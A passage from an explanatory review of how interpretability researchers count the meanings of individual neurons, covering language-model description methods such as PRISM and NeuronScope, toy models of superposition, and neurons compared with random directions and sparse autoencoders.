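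For ten high-scoring neurons, Gupta and Kumar also replaced the most activating patch of an image with other patches. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, while one from the neuron's other cluster lowered it. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real. The result fits less well with the claim that the neuron responds to both clusters, since a patch from either should then keep it active. One possible explanation is that the rest of the image also affects the activation, and the network no longer detects foliage in a patch pasted among columns.

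## Counting the meanings of neurons in language models

Most counts of the concepts image neurons encode start from a list written in advance. A comparable list for a transformer language model would be much harder to write, because a neuron's activation on a token can depend on the surrounding text as well as the token itself. A neuron might respond to a word, to the same word only in legal documents, to the end of a common phrase, or to any French text.

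To count a neuron's meanings, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most, have a person or a language model describe what those texts share, and test how well the description predicts the neuron's activations. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and real activations, because IoU can't be computed without labelled masks. The meaning count is the number of different descriptions needed to explain the neuron.

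### One neuron, four collections of text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found that a neuron's description can depend heavily on which texts the researcher uses. BERT is an early transformer that turns a sentence into lists of numbers. They gave it 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that the last layer produces for a marker at the start and treated each number as the activation of one neuron.

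On Quora, the sentences that activate neuron 221 most are questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they are statements that begin with a date and describe past events. In the novels, they describe characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who saw only one of these groups of sentences would probably conclude that the neuron has one clear meaning.

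Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten top sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Across the four collections, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

That average is an unreliable count of meanings. The paper reports a sample of 25 neurons, but its results table divides those 25 among the four collections, with five to eight in each. This suggests that 25 is the number of sentence sets and that the average comes from fewer neurons. The count also depends on the number of collections. With only one, most neurons would have seemed to have one meaning, and a fifth could have raised the average above 2.5.

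More seriously, the neurons did no better than random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of all 768 numbers. Annotators agreed on a pattern for 82% of those directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT giving similar numbers to sentences on similar subjects, so that the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to share a subject. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences differ from one collection to the next. A few unusual sentences turn up repeatedly, and one Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is a top sentence for 56 neurons. But the effect persisted when the researchers left out the most unusual sentences.

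Some neurons do behave consistently. Within one collection, a word's frequency rises or falls steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. This happens in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, where chance would produce almost none.

Pooling the collections might not reveal all of a neuron's patterns. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ten highest activations from each pair of collections, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, the ten strongest sentences of the pooled pair would all come from one collection, so the list would no longer show the other collection's pattern.

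*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) takes a more optimistic view of mixed text. It studies neurons that help predict one particular next token, using the Pile, a corpus with many kinds of source. Each list of top examples draws on at least two of these kinds, which makes a consistent pattern more convincing. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

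### One description for each neuron

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model GPT-4 to describe neurons automatically. GPT-4 reads excerpts in which a neuron is highly active and writes a short description of the neuron. It then uses that description to guess the neuron's activation on each token of a set of excerpts. The description's score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

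They did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. OpenAI, where they worked, reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons, less than 1% of the total, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were "not very interesting".

A low score doesn't show that a neuron has many meanings. OpenAI suggests that the neuron might represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept that people have no word for. GPT-4 may also have described the neuron badly, since its descriptions were worse than those written by people.

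A high score doesn't show that a neuron has one meaning. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8. For each, they wrote sentences containing words that fit the description and collected others containing words that activate the neuron. The neurons fired on 64% of the words that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the words that made them fire fit. For example, GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to days of the week, but the neuron didn't fire on one "Thursday" and did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

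The two measures disagree because of how Bills and colleagues chose the excerpts for scoring. According to Huang and colleagues, five of the ten excerpts are those where the neuron is most active, and the other five are random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001", which is unlikely.

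By the same arithmetic, the score can miss additional meanings. If a second meaning occurs in one excerpt out of 10,000, the chance that five random excerpts include it is about 0.05%. If it also activates the neuron less strongly than the main meaning, it won't appear in the five excerpts that activate the neuron most. A neuron could have dozens of such meanings, and a description of only its main meaning could still score close to 1.

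Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these neurons as described. They replaced a neuron's activation on one input with its activation on another, and checked whether the network's answer changed accordingly. They found no evidence that it did.

### Neurons that fire on many word sequences

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started from a property of the text and looked for the neurons that detect it, rather than starting from a neuron and looking for a description. Their method, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier to recognise the property from the activations of at most *k* neurons. With *k* = 1, it finds the single neuron that best detects the property, much like Fong and Vedaldi's assignment of concepts to image neurons. They applied it to more than 100 properties in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion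 parameters.

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues used 21 compound words whose parts mean something different on their own, such as "social security" and "prime factors". They looked for neurons that fire on the compound but not on other word pairs containing one of its parts, and found many that distinguished the compound from the other pairs almost perfectly. On the test data, each of these neurons looked like a detector for one phrase.

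On a much wider range of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. A neuron in an early layer of the smallest model fires on "factors" after "prime", but also on part of "International Coven". The network can still recognise "social security" by combining neurons. Three neurons all fire on that phrase but otherwise mostly respond to different things, so their sum separated it nearly perfectly from every other sequence the researchers observed.

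A list of top examples would have hidden almost all of this. Gurnee and colleagues first ran the "prime factors" neuron on 300 million tokens. When they ran it on 10 billion, 16 of its top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe", because the larger corpus contained more of the rare text that activates the neuron most. They don't report how many sequences the neuron responds to in total, so their result can't be compared with the figure of about ten.

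Gurnee and colleagues argue that neurons inside a fully connected block are more likely to be individually meaningful than the numbers passed between layers, because the block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the numbers passed between layers in BERT, so it isn't surprising that random directions did as well as individual numbers. But the Pythia neuron is inside a fully connected block, and its apparent meaning still changed with the text.

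In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seem to have one meaning each, such as "this text is in French" or "this is code in the language Go". Setting one such neuron to zero in the smallest model raised its prediction error on French text by 8% on average and barely changed its error on other text. They don't claim that these neurons have only one meaning. Proving that would require searching billions of tokens for rare exceptions, and the French neuron also fires on French names in text that isn't French.

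A test can easily miss part of a neuron's behaviour. Another neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 above 0.95 when the researchers compared titles with a sample of other tokens. But in the raw counts, titles made up less than half of the neuron's activations. The rest were section headings, which many people would count as the same meaning.

### Five descriptions for each neuron

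Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, give each neuron several descriptions. PRISM works as follows:

1. Run a large collection of web text through the network in excerpts of 512 tokens, and rank the excerpts by the neuron's average activation.
2. Take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of that ranking.
3. Use a separate language model to turn each excerpt into a point, so that similar texts lie close together, and divide the points into five clusters with k-means.
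4. Show the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster, with the most active tokens marked, and ask for a short description.

PRISM gives every neuron five descriptions because the researchers set the number of clusters in advance. They chose five to balance coverage against readability, and leave other numbers to future work. PRISM therefore measures how similar the five descriptions are to one another, not how many meanings a neuron has. For one unit, Gemini mentioned units of time in nearly all five descriptions, so a person would count one meaning rather than five. An earlier OpenAI list had marked one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but its PRISM descriptions included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

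To test a description, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten texts that fit it and compared the neuron's average activation on these with its activation on 1,000 random texts. The score is the probability that a fitting text activates the neuron more than a random one, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives averages for about 60 neurons or features per network. Some researchers study sparse-autoencoder features, which are directions from a learned dictionary, instead of neurons. The second-to-last column is derived from the two columns before it.

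| Network and unit | Best of five descriptions | Average of all five | Average of the other four | Single description from an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| The same neurons, descriptions swapped at random | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.49 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small, sparse-autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
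| Gemma 2, sparse-autoencoder features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the first column, where PRISM scores 0.85 on GPT-2 XL neurons and single descriptions score 0.64. That comparison favours PRISM, because its score is the best of five descriptions. Descriptions that belong to other neurons reach 0.65 when scored the same way, so it is fairer to compare 0.85 with 0.65, which is still a clear improvement.

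The other four descriptions matter more for counting meanings. In GPT-2 XL they average 0.60, well above the 0.49 for swapped descriptions, so many of these neurons probably respond to more than one of the things described. In Llama they average slightly below chance, so most of the five descriptions of a typical neuron name something that doesn't reliably activate it, and counting them as meanings would inflate the total. The same is true of both sets of sparse-autoencoder features.

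This also makes the similarity measure hard to interpret. Llama's descriptions vary the most and are often nearly as dissimilar as random ones. Kopf and colleagues say its features are probably more diverse, but five wrong descriptions of a neuron would also have little in common. The sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma 2 have the most similar descriptions. Kopf and colleagues take this as a sign that each feature has fewer meanings, though the low scores make that uncertain too. Similarity shows no consistent trend from early to late layers.

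One co-author labelled six sets of clusters without seeing Gemini's descriptions and rated how varied each set was. The ratings agreed closely with PRISM's similarity measure, but six cases and one rater are too few to show that the measure works in general.

Ranking excerpts by average activation probably also hides some meanings. If a neuron fires strongly on a two-word phrase and stays near zero for the other 510 tokens, the excerpt's average barely rises. PRISM should therefore be better at finding neurons that respond to a subject or style than at finding neurons that respond to short phrases, like those Gurnee and colleagues found in early layers.

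Weaker activations added little. When Kopf and colleagues sampled from the top 25% of excerpts instead of the top 1%, GPT-2 XL's scores didn't change. Descriptions based on the weakest quarter scored 0.69 for the best of five and 0.53 on average, about the same as swapped descriptions. In vision networks, too, the weakest activations mostly produced labels that weren't specific to the neuron.

### A count that varies between neurons

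*NeuronScope* doesn't give every neuron the same number of meanings. It uses several language-model agents, each with its own task. One reads the texts that activate a neuron most, taken from chatbot conversations and web pages, and writes a broad explanation that keeps every plausible cue. Another splits the explanation into single conditions. A third groups conditions that mean similar things, and the number of groups is the meaning count. The table shows the average count per neuron in four layers of each network, from early to late:

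| Network | Earliest layer | Second | Third | Latest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.05 | 5.53 | 4.70 | 4.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.48 | 2.49 | 2.22 | 2.32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.29 | 2.37 | 2.26 | 2.42 |

The number of meanings per neuron hardly changes with depth but is about twice as high in Llama as in the other two models. Llama's neurons might really have more meanings, but they are also the hardest to describe, which could raise the count. The average correlation between a description and the neuron's activations is 0.39 to 0.52 for Llama and 0.55 to 0.66 for the others. An agent that can't find the pattern in a set of texts may list more possible cues, which would then form more groups. PRISM's results for Llama have the same ambiguity.

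*NeuronScope* groups the parts of a written explanation, not the texts themselves, so the count depends on how much the first agent writes. It would help to know how many groups the agents find in randomly chosen texts. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators sometimes saw patterns in random sentences, and a language model told to keep every plausible cue could easily do the same. *NeuronScope*'s main results compare the method only with a version that skips the final step, in which an agent rewrites each description to raise its score. Rewriting improves the scores by 0.05 to 0.10 but can't change the count, because the groups are already fixed.

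The paper plots the score against the number of rewrites for 20 neurons in Llama. The score rises at first but improves little after about five rounds. This shows when to stop editing a description, but it doesn't measure how many descriptions a neuron needs.

None of these studies reproduces or contradicts a plateau near ten, because none plots how well the descriptions fit as the number of meanings grows. PRISM stops at five by design, and the averages of 2.2 to 5.5 in *NeuronScope* don't measure how much each additional meaning improves the prediction. To draw such a curve, a researcher would have to predict a neuron's activations from one description, then from two combined, and so on past ten, and score each prediction on new texts. Mu and Andreas's language-inference curve, which was still rising past thirty, can't substitute for it because it used logical formulas over a fixed list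 of words.

Researchers can still use a fixed list of labels for transformers. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, used standard categories such as parts of speech and news topics. For each category, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation, then measured how much the lists overlapped. As in the BERT study, a unit is one of the numbers passed between layers. In Gemma-2-2B, about 38% of the listed units were on the lists for all four parts of speech, and nearly 9% were on the lists for all 14 topics in another dataset.

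These percentages also depend on the labels. A unit counts as shared only if it is on every list, so adding categories can only reduce the number of shared units. A unit that is highly active on almost every word will be on every list even if it distinguishes none of the categories. Fereidouni and colleagues acknowledge that overlap is a coarse measure, since a shared unit may have clearly different activations for different categories. So they also compare the full distribution of each unit's activations across categories, but neither measure counts how many meanings a neuron has.

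### How texts and clusters change the count

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of texts can matter. Suppose a neuron fires most strongly on a German word that occurs in 30 of a corpus's million excerpts, a little less on "prime factors", which occurs in 300, and less still on "social security", which occurs in 3,000. Everything else activates it more weakly. The table shows the texts that three selection methods would typically give a person or language model to describe.

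| Selection | German word | "Prime factors" | "Social security" | Weaker activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 strongest of 1,000,000 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 strongest of 30,000 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000 spread over the strongest 1% of 1,000,000 | 3 | 30 | 300 | 667 |

The top 20 texts from the largest corpus suggest that the neuron has one meaning. Those from the smaller corpus suggest two, and the German word looks like an accident. In this example, more data makes the neuron appear simpler. Wider samples favour common meanings over the strongly activating ones that dominate the top examples. A sample from the top 1% includes all three meanings, but the German word accounts for only three texts in a thousand, so a clustering algorithm will almost certainly group them with something else.

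The number of clusters then limits the count. K-means divides the texts into as many groups as the researcher asks for, even if they all concern the same thing. If the neuron has more meanings than there are clusters, some clusters must combine several. One of PRISM's descriptions for GPT-2 XL covers the health benefits of avocado, colour-testing tools, teriyaki chicken wings and the identification of parasites in reptiles, among other things. This description of a single cluster could contain four or more meanings, or none if Gemini listed the subjects of the texts without finding what activates the neuron.

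Having a language model write new texts to test a description can help with such cases, but these texts can miss cases too. In a blog post on scoring methods, the research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop". A language model asked for examples might write only sentences with "don't stop" and none with "won't stop". If the feature responded to just one of the two phrases, the generated texts could make the description look entirely right or entirely wrong.

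People who count patterns by hand also disagree. Bolukbasi and colleagues' six annotators all looked for properties shared by several of the ten sentences in a set, but the number they found ranged from fewer than 0.6 per set on average to 1.6. That relative difference is larger than the one between Llama and Gemma in *NeuronScope*.

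## What theory predicts about features per neuron

Counts of concepts and meanings in trained networks depend on the labels, cut-offs and clusters that researchers choose. Theorists avoid these choices by building toy models, which are small networks whose inputs are made of known features. A feature is one property of the input, such as the presence of a floppy ear, and in a toy model each feature is one number in the input. Theorists can then use the trained weights to count how many features each neuron responds to and study what raises or lowers that number.

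### Five features in two neurons

The main theoretical reason to expect several features per neuron is superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are not perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and recover all five. When features were rarely active, their directions pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

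Call the two numbers neurons A and B, and plot A's activation horizontally and B's vertically. Each feature is an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are 72° apart. A neuron's response to a feature is the arrow's extent along that neuron's axis, which is the cosine of the angle for A and the sine for B:

| Feature | Angle | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
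| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron A responds to all five features and neuron B to four. If we count only responses stronger than 0.5 in either direction, A has three features and B still has four. With a cut-off of 0.9, A has one and B has two. Rotating the pentagon by 9° would make both neurons respond to all five features, and the network would work exactly as before.

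To recover a feature, the network multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's row of the table and adds the results. If only feature 1 is active, the activations are 1.00 and 0.00, and the five sums are 1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two negative sums. Subtracting a constant before the ReLU also removes the two 0.31s, and slightly longer arrows offset the amount subtracted from feature 1.

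This fails when certain features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both on, the activations are 0.19 and 0.59, and feature 2 has the largest sum, 0.62. The network therefore outputs a feature that is absent and misses the two that are present. If each feature is active on half of all inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active 81% of the time. If each is active on 10% of inputs, this happens only 8% of the time, so errors are rare enough to be acceptable.

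### When a feature gets its own neuron

In Elhage and colleagues' experiment with five features of unequal importance, the network represented only the two most important ones when all features were always active, and gave each its own dimension. When each feature was active 20% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was active 10% of the time, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

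The ReLU matters as much as the rarity because it removes negative errors when only one feature is active. Without it, a spurious −0.81 is as harmful as a spurious 0.81, and a linear network never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions.

The pentagon packs 2.5 features into each neuron, yet its neurons respond to 4.5 features on average. The two figures are related by

features each neuron responds to = (features ÷ neurons) × neurons each feature uses

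Here that is 2.5 × 1.8, because feature 1 uses one neuron and the other four use both. Theory mostly concerns the first factor, the number of features per dimension. In a larger model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that this number rises as features become rarer, but levels off at one and again at two over wide ranges of rarity. Doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features learned. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the same ratio as a baseline for toy models, but notes that it was never intended for general use.

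The second factor depends on whether features line up with neurons. Nothing encourages them to in the models above, because rotating the arrows doesn't affect how well the network works. Applying a ReLU to the neurons themselves does encourage features to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues did this with ten features and five neurons, training 1,000 networks at each level of rarity and examining the best one. The last column below follows from the codes they describe.

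| How often each feature is active | Neurons with a feature of their own | Shared neurons | Features in the shared neurons | Features each shared neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 | 0 | |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 | 4 |

In the last row, each feature is represented by a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them. This number depends on the size of the layer. If a layer used every possible pair, each neuron would respond to ten features in a layer of eleven neurons and to 100 in a layer of 101. Elhage and colleagues expect that more features would lead to denser codes, with more than two neurons per feature.

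They also trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Many of its neurons have one primary feature with a large weight and several secondary ones with small weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron nearly all come from the primary feature, while weaker ones are much more mixed. This may partly explain why image neurons look more polysemantic when researchers include weak activations.

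### Dividing up the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain which features share by treating a layer's dimensions as a budget. A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension it gets:

capacity of feature i = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² ÷ Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the feature's arrow, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the pentagon, each feature has a capacity of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.31² + 0.81² + 0.81² + 0.31²) = 0.4, so the five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions.

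Training should give each feature more capacity until a little more would bring the same benefit for any of them. Some features are important enough to reach a full dimension before that point, and some are too unimportant to get any capacity, so only the features in between share dimensions. If the benefit of extra capacity grows as a feature gets more of it, no features fall in between, and each gets a whole dimension or none.

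Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that has to add up the squares of its features, each multiplied by its importance, using too few neurons. A feature shares if its importance lies between

2λ ÷ (k − 1) and λ

where λ is the importance that earns a full dimension, which depends on how many features compete for how many neurons. The kurtosis, k, measures how far a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. A feature that is active with probability p, and takes a random value from a symmetric range when it is, has k = 9 ÷ 5p. Above p = 60%, k falls below 3 and no features share. At 10%, features share if their importance is within a factor of 8.5 below λ, and at 1%, within a factor of about 90.

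The number of features that share dimensions depends on how quickly importance falls off. If each feature is 20% less important than the one before, the formulas give nine features sharing three dimensions at p = 10%, and twenty sharing four at p = 1%. So this theory can produce a figure near ten, but only for certain choices of rarity and importance.

Capacity also doesn't determine how many features one neuron responds to. Suppose 20 features share 10 neurons, with half a dimension each. They could form ten opposite pairs, one per neuron, so that each neuron responds to two features. They could also form a single group spread over all ten dimensions, where each neuron can respond to all 20. Scherlis and colleagues call these groups blocks. They show that every arrangement that uses all the available capacity is made of blocks, and that features interfere only within a block. Their model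 always forms one large block of shared features, while Elhage and colleagues' models often form many small ones, so the two lead to very different expectations of how many features a single neuron responds to.

Two more recent toy models show that the same features and the same number of neurons can give different ratios of features to neurons, because the number of features the network represents can also vary. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), all features are equally important, but the network can still leave some out while others overlap. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the network tends to represent frequent features, and the strength of weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights, changes how many it represents.

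### Sharing by chance

A neuron can also end up with two features even when the network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) trace this to the random weights a network starts with. In their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, they calculate how often it should happen.

Before training, each feature happens to be slightly better matched to one neuron than to the rest. Training strengthens large weights, while a penalty on activations shrinks all weights by the same amount, so the best-matched neuron tends to take over the feature completely. With m neurons, two features have the same best match with probability 1/m. In half of these collisions their weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and at least one of them loses the neuron. In the other half the signs are opposite, the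 output ReLU keeps the two apart, and both stay. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of shared neurons is roughly

n² ÷ 4m

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. The experiments covered layers between these two sizes, and their results matched the formula well. This kind of sharing disappears only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, about 65,000 here, although 256 neurons would be enough to make superposition unnecessary.

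This model allows at most two features per neuron, one for each sign, but that limit comes from how its output separates features. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that unrelated features could also share a neuron if they never occur in the same context, which might allow more than two.

Each training input contains exactly one feature, so features that share a neuron never appear together and sharing does no harm. A reader of the report predicted that there would be much less sharing if features sometimes occurred together. Lecomte agreed that the result depends on the one-feature assumption, but considered it fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely coincide. The penalty on activations is uncommon in practice, and the report leaves open whether nonlinear neurons alone would have the same effect.

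### How many features a layer can hold

Superposition has an upper limit, which Elhage and colleagues take from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers from a shorter one when most of the entries are zero. A space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, growing exponentially with the number of dimensions. But the network also has to tell apart all the features that are active at the same time. If each of n features is active with probability p, the number of neurons must be at least some constant times n × p × log(1/p). Rearranged, this gives

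features ÷ neurons ≤ constant ÷ (p × log(1/p))

Compared with features active 10% of the time, the limit is about five times higher for features active 1% of the time and about 33 times higher for those active 0.1% of the time. We can't calculate the number of features per neuron from this limit without the constant. The limit also applies only to the ratio of features to neurons across the whole layer, so a single neuron could respond to many more features than the ratio suggests, or to just one.

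The limit concerns storing and recovering features. Networks also compute with features, and the absolute-value experiment shows that they can do this in superposition. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a proof by Hänni and colleagues that superposition helps a network emulate circuits efficiently. Computing can require more neurons than storage does, so the storage limit may overestimate how many features fit in a layer that also computes with them.

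### From toy models to trained networks

Elhage and colleagues compare their predictions with real networks only in broad terms. Both kinds of network have layers that mix single-feature neurons with polysemantic ones. In the image classifier InceptionV1, the polysemantic share rises with depth, which fits the theory if later layers detect rarer things. In transformer language models, neurons in the first fully connected layer are often extremely polysemantic, perhaps because they distinguish rare uses of the same token. Gurnee and colleagues found early-layer neurons that fire on many unrelated word sequences, which fits this pattern well. The meaning counts in *NeuronScope* hardly change with depth, which fits less well, but that method may be too coarse to detect the difference.

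Finding polysemantic neurons doesn't show which mechanism produced them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that evidence for superposition requires recovering more features from a layer than it has neurons, which a collection of neuron labels can't establish. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that neurons can also be polysemantic when features and neurons are equal in number, because the features may lie at an angle to the neurons. In language models, some apparent mixing may come from the words themselves. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of polysemanticity can be misleading when inputs for different concepts share a word form, such as the two senses of "bank".

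To predict a number for Mu and Andreas's scene network, a theorist would need to know how rare and how important its features are. Elhage and colleagues list estimating both as an open problem. The theorist would also have to match features to Broden's labels. One of Elhage and colleagues' working definitions of a feature is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. By that definition, sports fields might be one feature, although Mu and Andreas's formula needs eight labels for them. None of these toy models predicts ten for real networks, and such a prediction would be a count of features, not of the labels in a formula.

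Even when all the features are known, graded responses have no natural whole-number count. An effective number of features avoids the need for a cut-off. It is 5 for five equal responses and close to 1 when one response dominates. A common formula squares each response, then divides the square of the sum of these squared values by the sum of their squares. It gives 3.3 for both neurons in the pentagon. Using the unsquared sizes of the responses instead gives 4.2 for neuron A and 3.8 for neuron B, and nothing in the network gives a reason to prefer either formula.

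With Mu and Andreas's method for image neurons, the answer for neuron A would depend on how long the formula may be. If each feature is active on 10% of inputs, with a strength anywhere between 0 and 1, the top 0.5% of A's activations all come from inputs where feature 1 is active, so the best single label is feature 1, with an IoU of 0.05. But about 60% of the inputs in that top 0.5% also contain feature 2 or feature 5, which raise the activation. The formula feature 1 AND (feature 2 OR feature 5) scores about 0.15, and excluding features 3 and 4, which lower the activation, raises the score to about 0.17.

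## Neurons compared with other units of analysis

If a layer represents features as directions that each involve many neurons, a researcher who labels neurons one at a time may be labelling the wrong units. The plateau that Mu and Andreas found near ten concepts seems to support that worry, because the formulas stop improving while most of each neuron's behaviour is still undescribed. But their curve covers only neurons, and showing that another unit would do better requires putting both through the same test.

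### From the plateau to the choice of unit

The case against neurons as the unit of analysis starts with how poorly the ten-concept formulas fit them, with an average IoU of 0.099. Many neurons also respond to unrelated things. Mu and Andreas found this in 31% of their sample, and La Rosa and colleagues found it in about 85% of theirs when they included weaker activations. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives polysemantic neurons as one of the main reasons to treat directions (weighted sums of neurons) as the functional unit of a network instead. The reasoning is that a network may spread a feature over several neurons, and researchers can often find a weighted sum that responds to one feature even where no single neuron does.

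The low score is weak support for this conclusion, because it may come from the labels and the on-off mask, which would lower the score of any unit. A direction that responded perfectly to vertical rails would also get a long formula and a poor fit. Long formulas don't show that a neuron mixes concepts either, because more than two thirds of those that Mu and Andreas inspected expressed one idea or a refinement of one. The polysemantic neurons are better evidence, but a neuron with two meanings could still be the best unit available if the alternatives have more.

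Gurnee and colleagues pointed out another advantage of neurons, which is that the network applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. If a feature has its own neuron, a ReLU can remove small amounts of interference from that feature alone. But if the feature is spread over several neurons, the ReLU acts on each neuron's share of it together with everything else that neuron carries.

The same nonlinearity complicates the case for directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* points out that scaling up a layer's activations can switch neurons in later layers on or off. Scaling doesn't change the direction, so the direction alone isn't enough to predict what the rest of the network will do.

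Mu and Andreas call neuron-level explanations "fundamentally limited" because these explanations can't detect concepts distributed over several neurons. They also see two advantages. A concept that lines up with one neuron is evidence that the network has separated it from other concepts. Labelling neurons also leaves the activations as they are, which avoids a dispute about methods that train a classifier on a whole layer. A complex enough classifier may learn the concept during its own training, so its success doesn't prove that the layer represents it.

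They also warn that a good formula isn't causal proof that a network encodes a concept, and that the lack of one doesn't prove the concept is absent.

### Neurons and random directions

The simplest alternative to a neuron is a random direction. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations". If that were true in general, counting concepts neuron by neuron would be arbitrary, since any other set of directions in the layer would give similar results.

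Bau and colleagues tested this claim on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. They used a random rotation to replace the layer's 256 activations at each position with 256 weighted sums of them. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the rotated network gives the same answers as the original. Then they counted how many different concepts had a detector. If all directions were equally good, the count should have stayed about the same, but it fell by 80%. They also tried partial rotations, and the larger the rotation, the more the count fell.

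Zhou and colleagues report a significant drop in both networks they rotated. The best single neuron also fitted better than the best rotated unit for most of the five concepts they compared.

Part of the disagreement with Szegedy and colleagues may come from how researchers judge a match. People who look only at the strongest examples can find a pattern in almost any direction, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did with BERT. IoU is stricter because the score also drops when the unit fires where the concept is absent.

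The 80% figure refers to the number of different concepts, which would also fall if many rotated units matched the same few common labels. Random directions are also a weak baseline. Suppose a concept is spread evenly over 16 of the 256 neurons, 16 being the number at which Fong and Vedaldi's combinations for objects peaked on average. The concept's direction then has a cosine of 0.25 with each of those neurons, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The best of 256 randomly rotated units would typically reach about 0.18. The 16 neurons would therefore align better with the concept than the rotated units, even though none of them stands for it.

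The rotation test shows that concepts are concentrated on fewer neurons than chance would predict, but it doesn't show that each concept has its own neuron. Fong and Vedaldi's learned combinations of neurons are a harder test, and they outperform the best single neuron for most concepts. However, learning these combinations requires labelled examples of each concept.

### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

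A sparse autoencoder learns directions without any labels. It is a network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For a list of activations x, a common version computes

a = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Da + c

Each number in a is the activation of one autoencoder feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the numbers in a)

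The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises using many features at once. A version called Top-K has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

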